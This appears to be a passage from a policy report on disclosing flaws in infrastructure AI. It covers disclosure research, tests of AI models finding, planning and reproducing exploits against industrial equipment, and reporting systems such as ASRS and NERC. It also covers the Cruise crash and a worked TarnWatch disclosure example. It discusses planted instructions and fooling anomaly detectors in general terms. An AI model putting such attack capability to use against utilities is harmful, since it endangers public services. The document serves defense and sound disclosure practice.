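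In a much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full disclosure with coordinated disclosure and found that full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the potential targets. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for LSE Business Review. Course notes from Temple University date the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

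The total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, but attacks on fully disclosed flaws began and ended earlier. Mitra and Ransbotham think this is because defenders responded faster and attackers moved on to flaws that still worked. In terms of the calculation, full disclosure raised both a and m.

This finding is less reassuring for infrastructure, because a plant that can't speed up its maintenance faces the earlier attacks but doesn't see them end sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws were being disclosed, presumably because defenders were overstretched. AI tools now find many flaws, so defenders may be overstretched much of the time.

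Ransbotham's doctoral thesis, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (2008), studied programs that pay researchers to report flaws. Attackers were as likely to exploit these flaws eventually as other flaws, but less likely to do so in the first week, and the flaws produced fewer alerts overall. A week's head start helps a plant much less than an office that can patch overnight, unless the plant's operator can apply a temporary mitigation in that time.

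Attackers have become much faster since these studies. Google's security company Mandiant put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for flaws from 2018–2019 and at five days for those from 2023. These averages cover only flaws that attackers exploited, so they show how soon an attack is likely to come if there is one.

### How fast vendors and plants respond

Disclosure seems to make vendors patch faster. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study, by some of the same researchers, in which early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. Vendors also patched flaws faster when CERT/CC had disclosed them. These findings are the best evidence for the old argument that publication forces vendors to act.

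There seem to be no comparable measurements of how fast plants install patches, but the reasons for delay are clear. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt a service people depend on. If a plant installs fixes only during a yearly shutdown, the average wait is six months even if the operator never misses one, compared with a five-day average for attacks.

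Secrecy about a flaw can keep its fix from reaching devices. SecurityWeek reported on Project Memoria, in which researchers examined 15 TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. Developers still fix this software, some of which is nearly 30 years old, but the fixes often don't reach the finished devices. The researchers largely blamed developers who fix flaws without assigning CVE numbers, since device makers and their customers then don't know there is a fix to install. This secrecy lowered the mitigation rate, possibly to zero for some devices.

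Operators can often apply a mitigation much sooner than a patch. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against exposed Siemens controllers. There was no single patch because there was no single flaw, according to Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. The advice was to take the controllers off the public internet, separate them from office networks and tighten access. A finder estimating m should therefore ask how long the quickest useful mitigation takes, since it may take an afternoon even if the permanent repair takes years.

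### Rediscovery before and after AI

Two studies from 2017 estimated the rate of rediscovery, which occurs when someone independently finds a flaw that someone else already knows about. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 privately held exploits and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris at Harvard examined records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated that 15–20% had a second finder within a year.

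The two estimates may differ because the studies looked at different kinds of flaws. People who keep exploits for private use probably choose flaws that are hard to find, while many researchers search the popular browsers at the same time. The estimates are about 0.5% and 1.4–1.9% a month if the rates are constant. Not every second finder is an attacker, so the risk from attackers would have been lower. In 2017 these were good reasons to think that a hard-to-find flaw could stay hidden for years.

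In November, Geller (2026) reported in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that the security company Forescout had used AI to find 99 flaws in 90 hours in ten TCP/IP stacks of the kind found throughout critical infrastructure. The researchers estimated that the work would have taken nine months without AI. Forescout's earlier search of such software, Project Memoria, had found nearly 100 flaws in 18 months.

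This kind of search does not require special access either. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how a commercially available Claude model, directed by open-source tools, found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used media framework. A person had to help confirm the flaw because the test environment at first hid the conditions that triggered it.

An attacker's AI can find many flaws in a program without finding the one a researcher is keeping secret. If the program contains N flaws and the AI finds k of them at random, the chance that it finds the secret one is k/N. If it finds 99 flaws, the secret one has a 50% chance of staying undiscovered if those 99 are half of the total, and a 90% chance if they are a tenth. So when a program has many flaws, each secret one is less likely to be found, but attackers have plenty of others to use.

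But the searches probably aren't random. Two people who give similar models the same code may well get overlapping results, and a finder who used AI to discover a flaw should assume that others can too. Outsiders can also reproduce withheld research, as happened within months with quantum circuits that Google had kept back. At a rediscovery rate of 0.10 a month, as in the calculation, about 70% of secrets would be out within a year. That rate no longer seems far-fetched for a flaw in widely available code, but no published measurement supports it.

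### Tests of AI on industrial equipment

Someone who knows about a flaw still has to turn it into an attack that works on a real device. The 2026 tests had mixed results on this step.

In one test, Forescout asked whether AI could adapt an existing exploit for one industrial controller to a similar model. Water utilities are among the users of such controllers (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). The attempt succeeded, but a researcher had to correct false leads and supply technical details. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in AI fees. When the researchers tried to extend the attack, the AI destroyed the controller.

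Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. That limits the result, although stronger models have appeared since, and the cost is small for anyone who wants to attack a utility. Perhaps the most worrying result is that once the basic exploit worked, the AI wrote variations on it within minutes. A published exploit for one controller could therefore endanger related controllers sooner than their owners expect. The destroyed controller also shows that a clumsy attacker may do more damage than intended.

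The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and tested whether they could plan an attack. Sabin reports nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models produced a successful plan about 90% of the time, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models did so 18–32% of the time. The best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded 36% of the time, and the best American one 5%. Frenos didn't name the models or use elaborate tools to guide them. It counted successful plans and didn't measure damage to real equipment.

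The result for downloadable models matters most when deciding what to keep secret. A company that hosts a model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but nobody can supervise a copy on an attacker's own computer. If downloadable models catch up with the best models, attackers will need less expertise to use what they learn from a vulnerability notice.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose steadily each time the models' computing budget grew by a given factor, with no sign of leveling off. An attacker who fails may therefore be able to do better by using more computing power, so a finder shouldn't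 judge a flaw safe just because an attempt to exploit it with a small computing budget failed.

These tests mainly concern ordinary software and the planning of attacks. They don't measure how quickly someone would rediscover a weakness that a utility's forecasting model learned from its own data. The value of secrecy probably differs a good deal between AI flaws:

- For planted instructions, secrecy about the general method is worth almost nothing, because it is already public and anyone can try new wording. A particular wording that gets past one product's filter may be worth withholding for a short time.
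- For an ordinary bug in widely available code, secrecy is losing value quickly, and the finder should plan on others finding it.
- For a learned weakness that depends on one site's data and settings, secrecy may still protect the site for a long time, provided that the attacker can't get the data or query the model. Publication would help few other operators, so there is also less to gain from it.

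In all three cases, faster mitigation lowers the risk whether or not anyone publishes. In the abstract that Schneier posted, Hathaway calls for investment in automated repair and for large-scale coordination of patches. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that resilience, the ability to keep services running through an attack, should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. Resilience may be the more realistic goal for old equipment that nobody can patch, since a published flaw is much less dangerous to a pumping station that can run safely by hand.

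## Working out what oversight needs to know

Estimates of attack and mitigation rates leave out people who neither attack a system nor repair it, such as legislators, regulators, researchers, customers and the public. These people can act on a problem only if someone tells them about it, but most don't need the details that would help an attacker most.

### Matching the facts to the purpose

Twenty-two US agencies require companies to report cyber incidents, through 13 forms and 10 websites, and only three agencies accept another's form. Jason Healey (2026) cites these federal government figures in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* Healey, a senior research scholar at Columbia University, expects attempts to merge the requirements to keep failing until governments work out why they want each report. He would first identify the decision a report is meant to inform, then base the deadline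 and the form's questions on that decision.

Industry groups had proposed something similar. The *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023), from the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Institute for Security and Technology, includes a model form and an appendix on why an authority would want the information. It puts the more technical questions in a separate part and recommends that authorities make that part optional or require it only from certain organizations.

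Applying Healey's approach to flaws in infrastructure AI gives a different list of facts for each purpose:

| Purpose | Facts needed | Facts rarely needed |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators decide whether the law works | How often systems fail, how severely, from what class of cause, and how long repairs take | The triggering input, the site, the operator's name |
| Regulators order an inspection or repair | The operator, site, product and version, what happened, who is at risk, and the state of the repair | The triggering input, unless the regulator tests the repair itself |
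| Researchers look for the same weakness elsewhere | The class of cause, the kind of model, what access the tester had, and the number of tries and failures | The site and its settings |
| Customers decide whether to keep using a product | The affected versions, the possible harm, the mitigation, and how quickly the vendor responded | The triggering input, other customers' sites |
| The public takes precautions or presses for repairs | The service affected, the harm, what to do, and whether the problem is fixed | The triggering input, the product's settings |

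The triggering input (the exact text or readings that make the model fail) is the detail that helps attackers most and is least useful for oversight. The main exception is that researchers need it if they want to check a vendor's claims. The site is harder to classify. A public notice can usually omit it before any harm occurs, but after an AI failure contaminates a water supply, people need to know whether it was theirs.

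A report must give both the number of failures and the number of decisions a system made to show how often it fails. California's outage assistant reviews about 500 requests a night, or roughly 180,000 a year. Ten bad recommendations in a year would be one in 18,000 for that assistant, but one in 20 for a system that made only 200 decisions. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a report that published both numbers.

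Legislators often lack figures like these even for ordinary cybersecurity. Stewart Scott's *Counting the costs* (Atlantic Council, 2025) argues that US policymakers have no reliable measure of how much harm incidents cause or which policies reduce it. A hearing has time for only a few cases. In December 2026, Leiserson's *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* illustrated the dangers to two House subcommittees with three cyber incidents and a technology outage. Legislators can learn from such cases what went wrong, but not how common those failures are.

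### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Confidential reports could supply many of these facts without informing attackers, and aviation has the longest experience with them. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but no mechanism existed for warning other airlines (NASA, 2021).

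In 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can use it to report hazards and their own mistakes. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The pilots' association AOPA explains that this separates the people who report from those who enforce aviation rules.

The FAA also offers people a reason to report. It may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it won't impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if four conditions hold:

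- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify it. NASA returns the strip of the form that identifies the reporter, who can use it as proof of filing. It then removes all other identifying details, including company names (NASA, 2017), and destroys the original. Reports that the analysts select for full analysis go into a public database. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can send an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it, but it can't order a repair.

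By the end of 2023 NASA had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to fixes. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather, and an FAA office arranged to correct a chart that disagreed with the controllers' version. The system finds real hazards, but it is harder to tell how many accidents it has prevented, since aviation has become safer for many other reasons.

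The reports also can't show how often something goes wrong. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims based only on the number of reports. A legislator who wants a failure rate needs mandatory reports or data from the machines.

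NASA presents its confidential reporting system for aviation as a complement to the work of the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which deal with accidents. The system works well for learning about near misses, partly because another channel exists for serious harm.

Reports about infrastructure AI would be harder to anonymize. A pilot's report is one of thousands, but anyone in the industry would recognize an account of an AI assistant that checks California's outage requests overnight. A reporting system for infrastructure might have to combine similar reports from several operators before publishing anything. It would also need something like the FAA's promise, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act probably doesn't cover model failures that don't involve an attacker.

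### NERC's published lessons

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's main power grid, keeps more information than NASA does. After a serious disturbance, utilities must send a short notification and can then join a slower, voluntary analysis of the cause, which NERC's *Electric Reliability Organization Event Analysis Process* (2019) describes.

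The process sorts events into five categories by their effect on the grid. Category 1 includes the loss of monitoring or control at a control center if it significantly affects operating decisions for at least 30 minutes. A participating utility writes a brief report on every qualifying event and a fuller analysis of the more serious ones, such as the unintended loss of 2,000 megawatts of generation. If other utilities could learn from the event, it also drafts a public "lesson learned", which technical groups and NERC staff review. The lesson leaves out confidential information and any details about a vendor that the utility hasn't coordinated with that vendor.

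One event can therefore produce several accounts. WECC, the regional body for western North America, publishes the lessons openly online but requires a nondisclosure agreement from anyone who wants the underlying reports (*Event Analysis & Brief Reports*). Government authorities can request the reports filed by US utilities. Unlike NASA, NERC knows who filed each report, so it can notice when a utility keeps having the same problem.

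A published lesson can be useful even if it doesn't name the utility involved. RTO Insider's *Lessons Learned* covers a case in which antivirus software made a utility's essential systems unusable. Other utilities can check their own antivirus software without knowing where this happened. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* calls for enough information to understand the problem and a clear account of how the outcome differed from what was intended. Every lesson since 2010 is online.

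This format would suit AI failures that come from how people use a model, such as relying on a forecast after a blackout. It is less suited to a weakness in a particular model, because a utility can't tell whether it has the same product if the lesson omits the vendor. NERC lets people share vendor details outside this process, and for AI they would often need to. The categories also depend on harm to the grid, so a dangerously wrong forecast that an operator caught in time might not qualify, though NERC encourages utilities to report such events.

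### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

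Cruise (2024) published the findings of a later investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel for Cruise and GM. More than 100 employees learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Employees planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging in meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and then answer questions. A poor internet connection disrupted the video. At the NHTSA meeting, the presenter also paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

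Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its written reports were incomplete. NHTSA requires an account of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the staff who reviewed it did not add it. In the second report, a week later, Cruise said there was nothing new. Cruise added that the car had pulled the woman forward only in the third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

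After the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, it insisted on seeing the full video, which Cruise uploaded on October 13. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxis, received the video on October 19. Reporters had seen only a clip that ended before the taxi hit the woman. Cruise was trying to correct early stories that wrongly blamed its car for the first collision, and it kept giving out its incomplete account after it had the full video.

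On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers. Cruise soon stopped driverless service in every city and recalled 950 vehicles for a software update. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and the company cut 24% of its staff. The woman, who had life-threatening injuries, reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM, according to a news story that ArcaMax carried.

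Cruise also paid three penalties. It first offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 but ended up paying $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. That November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise runs a safety compliance program and files annual reports. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, but the company later accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent. Regulators should be cautious about relying on an investigation commissioned by the company under scrutiny.

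The regulators needed one sentence saying that the car had moved again and dragged the woman. That sentence would have revealed no trade secret and nothing useful to an attacker. Without it, the DMV could not properly judge whether the cars were safe, and taxis with the same fault stayed on San Francisco's streets for another three weeks. NHTSA had the video within hours, but handing over raw data and waiting to see whether anyone spots the important part does not properly inform a regulator. An infrastructure vendor could make the same mistake by sending thousands of lines of model logs.

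Withholding information from the public is different from withholding it from regulators, because an informed regulator can still act. Cruise could have kept the video from reporters to protect the woman's privacy, as long as regulators had a full account, but it was not entitled to leave the public with a false impression. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers the failure to tell reporters the whole truth the "undeniably egregious" part of the case. A public notice about an AI flaw can omit the method of attack but should still state the main harm.

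The case is also a good reason to have more than one overseer. Cruise had shown the full video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials without technical problems. If the DMV had been the only agency involved, it might have learned of the dragging much later.

### Repeat offenders and candor

Anonymous summaries can hide utilities that fail repeatedly. A report of 12 failures reads the same whether 12 utilities had one each or one utility had them all. Customers can't avoid the worst utility, which faces no public pressure to improve. Secrecy can also delay lessons for years. Hackers broke into the security company RSA in 2011, but important facts emerged only a decade later, when nondisclosure agreements expired. According to *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, those facts included several missed chances to stop the hackers.

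Authorities that know a company's name can require it to improve its security, rather than only encourage it to. In November 2026, four US states settled with a medical services company over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of more than 13 million people. The company will pay $300,000 and must improve its security, or it will owe another $9.7 million (Smalley, 2026, *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*).

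Defenders of anonymity reply that companies are less candid when they expect publicity. In Britain, only 323 organizations reported ransomware attacks to the national fraud service in the year to March 2026, with reported losses of £270,000, or about £840 each. Heaton (2026), in *Why UK ransomware victims stay silent*, points out that a single mid-sized attack routinely costs more than that total, and blames stigma for the low figures. But reports to the service go to the police, not onto a public list of victims, so these figures also suggest that a private channel is not enough to make companies report.

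Public registers can also attract fake entries. Maine took its public database of data breaches offline in June 2026 after some appeared (Muncaster, 2026, *Maine Takes Breach Reporting Portal Offline After Fake Entries*). A false entry about a water utility could alarm the city it serves.

The argument from candor is persuasive for near misses and unexploited flaws, which an overseer might never hear about otherwise. It is much weaker for serious harm, which is harder to hide and which companies are often legally required to report anyway. The FAA draws roughly the same line by excluding accidents from its promise. It also excludes anyone with a recent violation, which partly addresses the complaint about repeat offenders. But that exclusion applies to individuals, so it does nothing to expose an airline with a pattern of mistakes.

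Regulators of infrastructure AI could reduce the problem without naming every operator. They would need to know who filed each report, even if the public did not. They could then publish how many operators had one failure, how many had several, and how many repairs were overdue. They could also name any operator that missed a repair deadline, a narrower step than the disputed one of naming utilities that break grid security rules. Operators that reported a flaw promptly and fixed it would stay anonymous, and the risk of being named would give slow ones a reason to hurry.

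## Sorting the details into public, restricted and withheld

A finding about a flaw contains about ten kinds of information, which rarely all need the same treatment. For each detail, the finder should ask what it would let a defender do, what it would let an attacker do, and what event would change those answers.

In the table below, public details are open to anyone. Restricted details go to a defined audience, usually operators or a sector's information-sharing group, under a Traffic Light Protocol label. Withheld details stay with the finder and the people who repair or test the system. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and thresholds are the levels at which it raises an alarm.

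| Detail | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains | Who should have it | When that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | A reason to check equipment and question the vendor | A reason to start looking | Restricted at first, then public | When operators have a mitigation, or word gets out |
| Product and version | Operators can tell whether the flaw affects them | A product to buy and practice on | Restricted at first, then public | When most known users have a mitigation, or sooner if private channels miss many of them |
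| Possible consequence | Operators can judge the urgency, and the public can take precautions | Little, because the product's purpose usually makes it obvious | Public | The exact steps from a wrong output to physical damage stay restricted |
| Mitigation | Protection, even without a patch | Sometimes a hint about the weak point | Public, with site instructions restricted | If specific advice would give the flaw away, publish broader advice |
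| Signs of attack | Operators can find an intruder | A list of habits to change | Restricted | When attacks spread faster than private warnings |
| Class of cause | Other vendors and researchers can look for the same weakness | A narrower search | Public in general terms | More detail can follow the repair |
| Triggering input | The vendor can reproduce the failure and test the repair | Most of the attack | Withheld | When nearly all sites have the repair, if researchers would learn from it |
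| Working exploit | Proof that the danger is real | The whole attack | Withheld, and even the vendor may not need it | Rarely, for example if attackers already share it and operators need it to test their defenses |
| Model weights, thresholds and training data | Almost nothing, except for whoever retrains or tests the model | A private copy to practice on without setting off alarms | Withheld | Rarely, because old training data can still describe the plant |
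| Name and location of the site | The site's staff and its regulator can act | A place to strike | Restricted to the operator and its regulator | After harm to the public, or when residents need to take precautions |

### The details that are hardest to place

Operators often have no fix for a flaw and must rely on mitigation advice. A security company's review of US water equipment found that 42% of the flaws had no fix (Udinmwen, 2026, *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix*). But specific advice can also help attackers. If a public notice tells operators to distrust one sensor while the pumps are starting, an attacker learns which sensor to alter and when. The notice can instead recommend checking all important readings against a second instrument. This takes operators more work, so they should also get the narrower advice in the restricted version.

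Signs of attack, which security teams call indicators of compromise, lose value once attackers know that defenders are looking for them. WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing group, lists some of them for members only. One item from June 2026 carries the restricted-sharing label TLP:AMBER and concerns Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group. Anyone can still learn from its title that the hackers mapped a network belonging to infrastructure in Utah, so the title of a restricted notice needs as much care as its text.

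Once attacks are under way, there is a stronger case for publishing the signs of attack. CISA includes these in its "cybersecurity advisories", which usually cover recent or continuing threats. In April 2026, it and other US agencies published one about attacks on industrial controllers. The Environmental Protection Agency urged water systems to search their networks for the signs listed in the advisory, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Alert from EPA* (2026). Attackers could also read the list, but utilities that intruders had already breached needed it more.

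Signs of an attack are harder to sort when the system uses AI. The clearest sign of a planted instruction may be its wording, but publishing that wording would also reveal the input that triggers the attack. Operators can instead watch for unusual behavior, such as an assistant opening files it has never needed. If an attacker fools a detector, the detector records nothing unusual, so operators need another sign, such as a disagreement between two instruments.

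A report can often give the number of affected sites instead of listing them. CISA confirmed in August 2026 that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 states in July. It named several of the states but gave no full list, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The total was enough to show utilities elsewhere that the problem was not local. A list of the systems would have helped attackers find those still online.

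### What CISA's advisories state and omit

CISA's notices on industrial equipment follow a standard form that matches most of the table. Its notice on LogixAI, the machine learning product with the open database, gives the affected versions and a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. It also lists the class of weakness from a standard list, the industry that uses the product, who reported the flaw and some general defenses. It gives the location only as "Worldwide" and omits any exploit, customer names or signs of attack.

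The notice is weakest in its description of the AI. Rockwell Automation explains in its own notice that engineers use LogixAI to run predictive models inside controllers. Both notices mention that an attacker might alter data, but neither explains whether altered data could change a prediction or what the controller would then do. An operator deciding whether to stop a production line for the update would want to know this, and publishing it would help an attacker very little.

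CISA's *InSAT MasterSCADA BUK-TS* (February 2026) covers two flaws in Russian control software used in energy, water and manufacturing. Both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and affected every version, and the vendor had not responded to CISA. The notice is labelled TLP:WHITE, the older name for TLP:CLEAR. Although no patch existed, CISA named the product, the class of each flaw and the web interfaces that contained them. It left out the text an attacker would have to enter to exploit them.

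That is more than the table normally lists as public before a repair. CISA itself judged that attackers could automate the attack, so the notice carried some risk. But without the vendor's help, CISA had no customer list and probably could not have reached most users privately. Users who read the notice could at least take the software off the internet or block access to the interfaces.

Two notices on similar equipment show how much one sentence about the consequence can add. One of them, CISA's February record *CVE-2026-24790* (2026), covers a machine that gas companies use to add a strong-smelling chemical to natural gas so that people notice leaks. Its whole description is that the machine's controller "can be remotely influenced, without proper safeguards or authentication". CISA also published a separate advisory, but public databases copy the description in the record. The maker had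 not responded to CISA, and the record's only advice was to contact the maker and keep systems up to date.

In April, CISA's *GPL Odorizers GPL750* (2026) explained that an attacker could make another company's machine put "too much or too little odorant" into a gas line. A manager with no security training can see from this that people might not smell a leak, while an attacker learns almost nothing, because adding odorant is all the machine does.

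CISA's alert to water utilities on July 30, 2026 advised them to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible. Attackers had changed passwords and disconnected controllers, which led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026). SecureWorld reports that CISA later said none of the July attacks had caused significant disruption. People who had to boil their water might disagree, so it is better to describe an attack's effects than to rate their severity.

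### A research paper in two versions

Researchers face the same problem when they publish evidence that others should be able to check. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, catalogs 41 ways in which language models can go wrong when one part of a system trusts another part's output without checking it. He divided his material into two sets:

- The public set contains the test procedure, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary results and notes on what he removed.
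- The restricted set contains the full transcripts and a list matching models to their providers. Affected providers can have it for repairs and later tests, and peer reviewers can have it in confidence.

Reviewers and providers can also get a cryptographic commitment, a code tied to the exact contents of the restricted archive that lets them confirm everyone received the same data.

The notes on removed material are worth copying because they let readers see what kind of material is missing. The list of providers seems less worth restricting, since the public paper names the models, including GPT-4o, and anyone can look up who makes them.

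Schwarz replaced details such as file paths and system commands with neutral placeholders where a model had produced something close to harmful code. He kept the order of the steps to show how the failure worked. This may suit a paper about general mechanisms, but a programmer or a capable AI model can often fill in ordinary commands from context. An outsider would probably find it harder to guess a plant's local details, such as which reading matters and at what level the alarm sounds. A report on a plant should therefore remove those details first, and perhaps the order of the steps as well.

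Schwarz's arrangement also leaves out the organizations that use the models. Providers can ask him for the full transcripts because he has already contacted them, but a water utility would not know the transcripts exist. In infrastructure, the finder or vendor therefore has to send operators the restricted version.

### How omissions fail

Restricted notices can leak. In July 2026 a reporter obtained a memo sent to members of the water industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*). The more common problem may be that outsiders work out the withheld details from what is already public.

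#### Patches and benchmarks

A patch shows where the old code was wrong. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested AI agents on 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The agents reproduced more than half of them using practical amounts of time and money. The choice of tools made little difference, but the message programmers attach to a fix was critical.

Release notes should state the consequence of a flaw and the urgency of the fix, because customers are slow to install silent fixes. The explanation of the faulty code can wait until customers have had time to update. Releasing a retrained model can also expose the old model's weakness, because anyone with both versions can look for cases where their answers differ.

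Benchmark scores can reveal a flaw that nobody has described. Suppose a vendor tests its detector on 12 kinds of false reading. The detector catches 95% of the false readings in each of 11 kinds, but only 9% in the other. If the vendor publishes all 12 scores, attackers learn which kind the detector usually misses. If it publishes only the average, 88%, it misleads buyers. The vendor could instead publish the average with a warning that one category scored below 50%, and give the full results to customers under a confidentiality agreement.

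#### Combinations of harmless facts

The April 2026 advisory on attacks against industrial controllers left out the CVE number of a flaw from 2021. But CISA's public catalog of exploited flaws lists that number in connection with the same attacks, as Tenable notes in *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities* (2026), so anyone who read both documents could identify the flaw. This probably did little harm, since the flaw had been public for years. Combining facts can also mislead readers, and Tenable cautions that nobody had confirmed that the flaw played any part in the attacks on more than 30 Minnesota communities that July.

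Withheld site names are especially easy to recover when the press has covered the project, as with California's outage assistant. Before relying on leaving a detail out, a finder should search for the facts that would still be published, all together, in news stories, purchasing records, job advertisements and the vendor's marketing.

#### What AI adds

AI has made this kind of reconstruction cheap for some software. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-GENIE, a system that tries to reproduce a flaw from its published CVE entry. It reproduced 51% of 841 flaws, at $2.77 each, according to *FORGE* (2026). At that price, an attacker doesn't need to choose carefully which notices to work on.

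CVE-GENIE needs the original code, and 110 of its attempts failed because it could not set up the software. Another 198 ran out of time or money, which should happen less often as models get better and cheaper. The closed code and unusual hardware of much industrial equipment are stronger obstacles, unless the attacker buys the equipment.

However, leaving out details still slowed some AI agents down in October 2025, around the time of the CVE-GENIE paper. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents and tested the best three on 80 real flaws in web software. These three did well on simple software libraries but consistently failed on services with several connected parts and a login. They also did poorly when information was missing. Models have improved a great deal since, so a finder can't count on the same delay now.

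All these tests used ordinary software, so none measured how easily an AI could reconstruct a weakness that a plant's model learned from the plant's own data. Reconstructing one would probably be harder without that data or a way to query the model, but a similar public dataset might be enough to build a stand-in for the model.

Before publishing a draft, a finder can test it on a colleague who doesn't know the finding. The colleague gets the draft, a capable AI model and whatever an outsider could buy or download, and tries to work out the triggering input. The model should run somewhere that keeps the draft confidential. If the colleague succeeds, the draft reveals too much. Failure is only mildly reassuring, since an attacker may have more time or a better model.

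### An invented case: forty water utilities

Suppose a researcher has a water utility's permission to test its anomaly detector, an AI model that monitors sensor readings and raises an alarm when they look wrong. The researcher finds that someone could make the detector miss a class of false readings. Forty utilities use the product, here called TarnWatch. The vendor needs nine months to retrain it, and nobody knows of an attack that has exploited the flaw.

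This is a learned weakness with no patch, so the researcher and the utility first look for a mitigation. They find that staff can compare the affected readings with a second instrument or a hand sample, and that the controller can enforce fixed limits that don't depend on the model. Most utilities could do both within six weeks.

#### The report to the vendor

> TarnWatch 4.0 to 4.2 can miss a class of false readings from treatment sensors. In offline tests from March 3 to 7, it missed 182 of 200 false recordings, but only 6 of 200 ordinary sensor faults. An attacker would need to change sensor data but would not need access to the model. Staff might then treat water based on wrong readings. The encrypted attachment contains the recordings, the detector settings and a script that repeats the test. Please reply within three business days and tell me which other products use this model.

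The researcher gives the vendor the triggering input because the vendor needs it to reproduce the failure and test the repair. The researcher leaves out any method of getting false readings into a live plant, since retraining the model doesn't require one. The report omits the weights and original training data because the vendor already has them. It also omits the utility's name and the plant's layout, which the utility can provide if the vendor needs them later.

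#### The notice to the sector sharing group

> TLP:AMBER. Recipients may also share this with contractors who maintain their detector. TarnWatch 4.0 to 4.2, which 40 water utilities use, can miss some false readings from treatment sensors, so readings may be wrong even when there is no alarm. The vendor expects to release a retrained version in nine months. Until then, compare treatment readings with a second instrument or a hand sample every shift, set fixed limits in the controller, and restrict who can change sensor data. Keep the detector on, because it still catches most ordinary faults. If two instruments disagree and you can't explain why, treat it as a possible attack and call the number below. We know of no attacks.

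The permission for contractors is needed because AMBER would not normally cover them. Contractors may be the only people who know how some of the equipment is set up. Udinmwen reports that contractors may have connected most of the exposed water controllers without the utilities realizing it.

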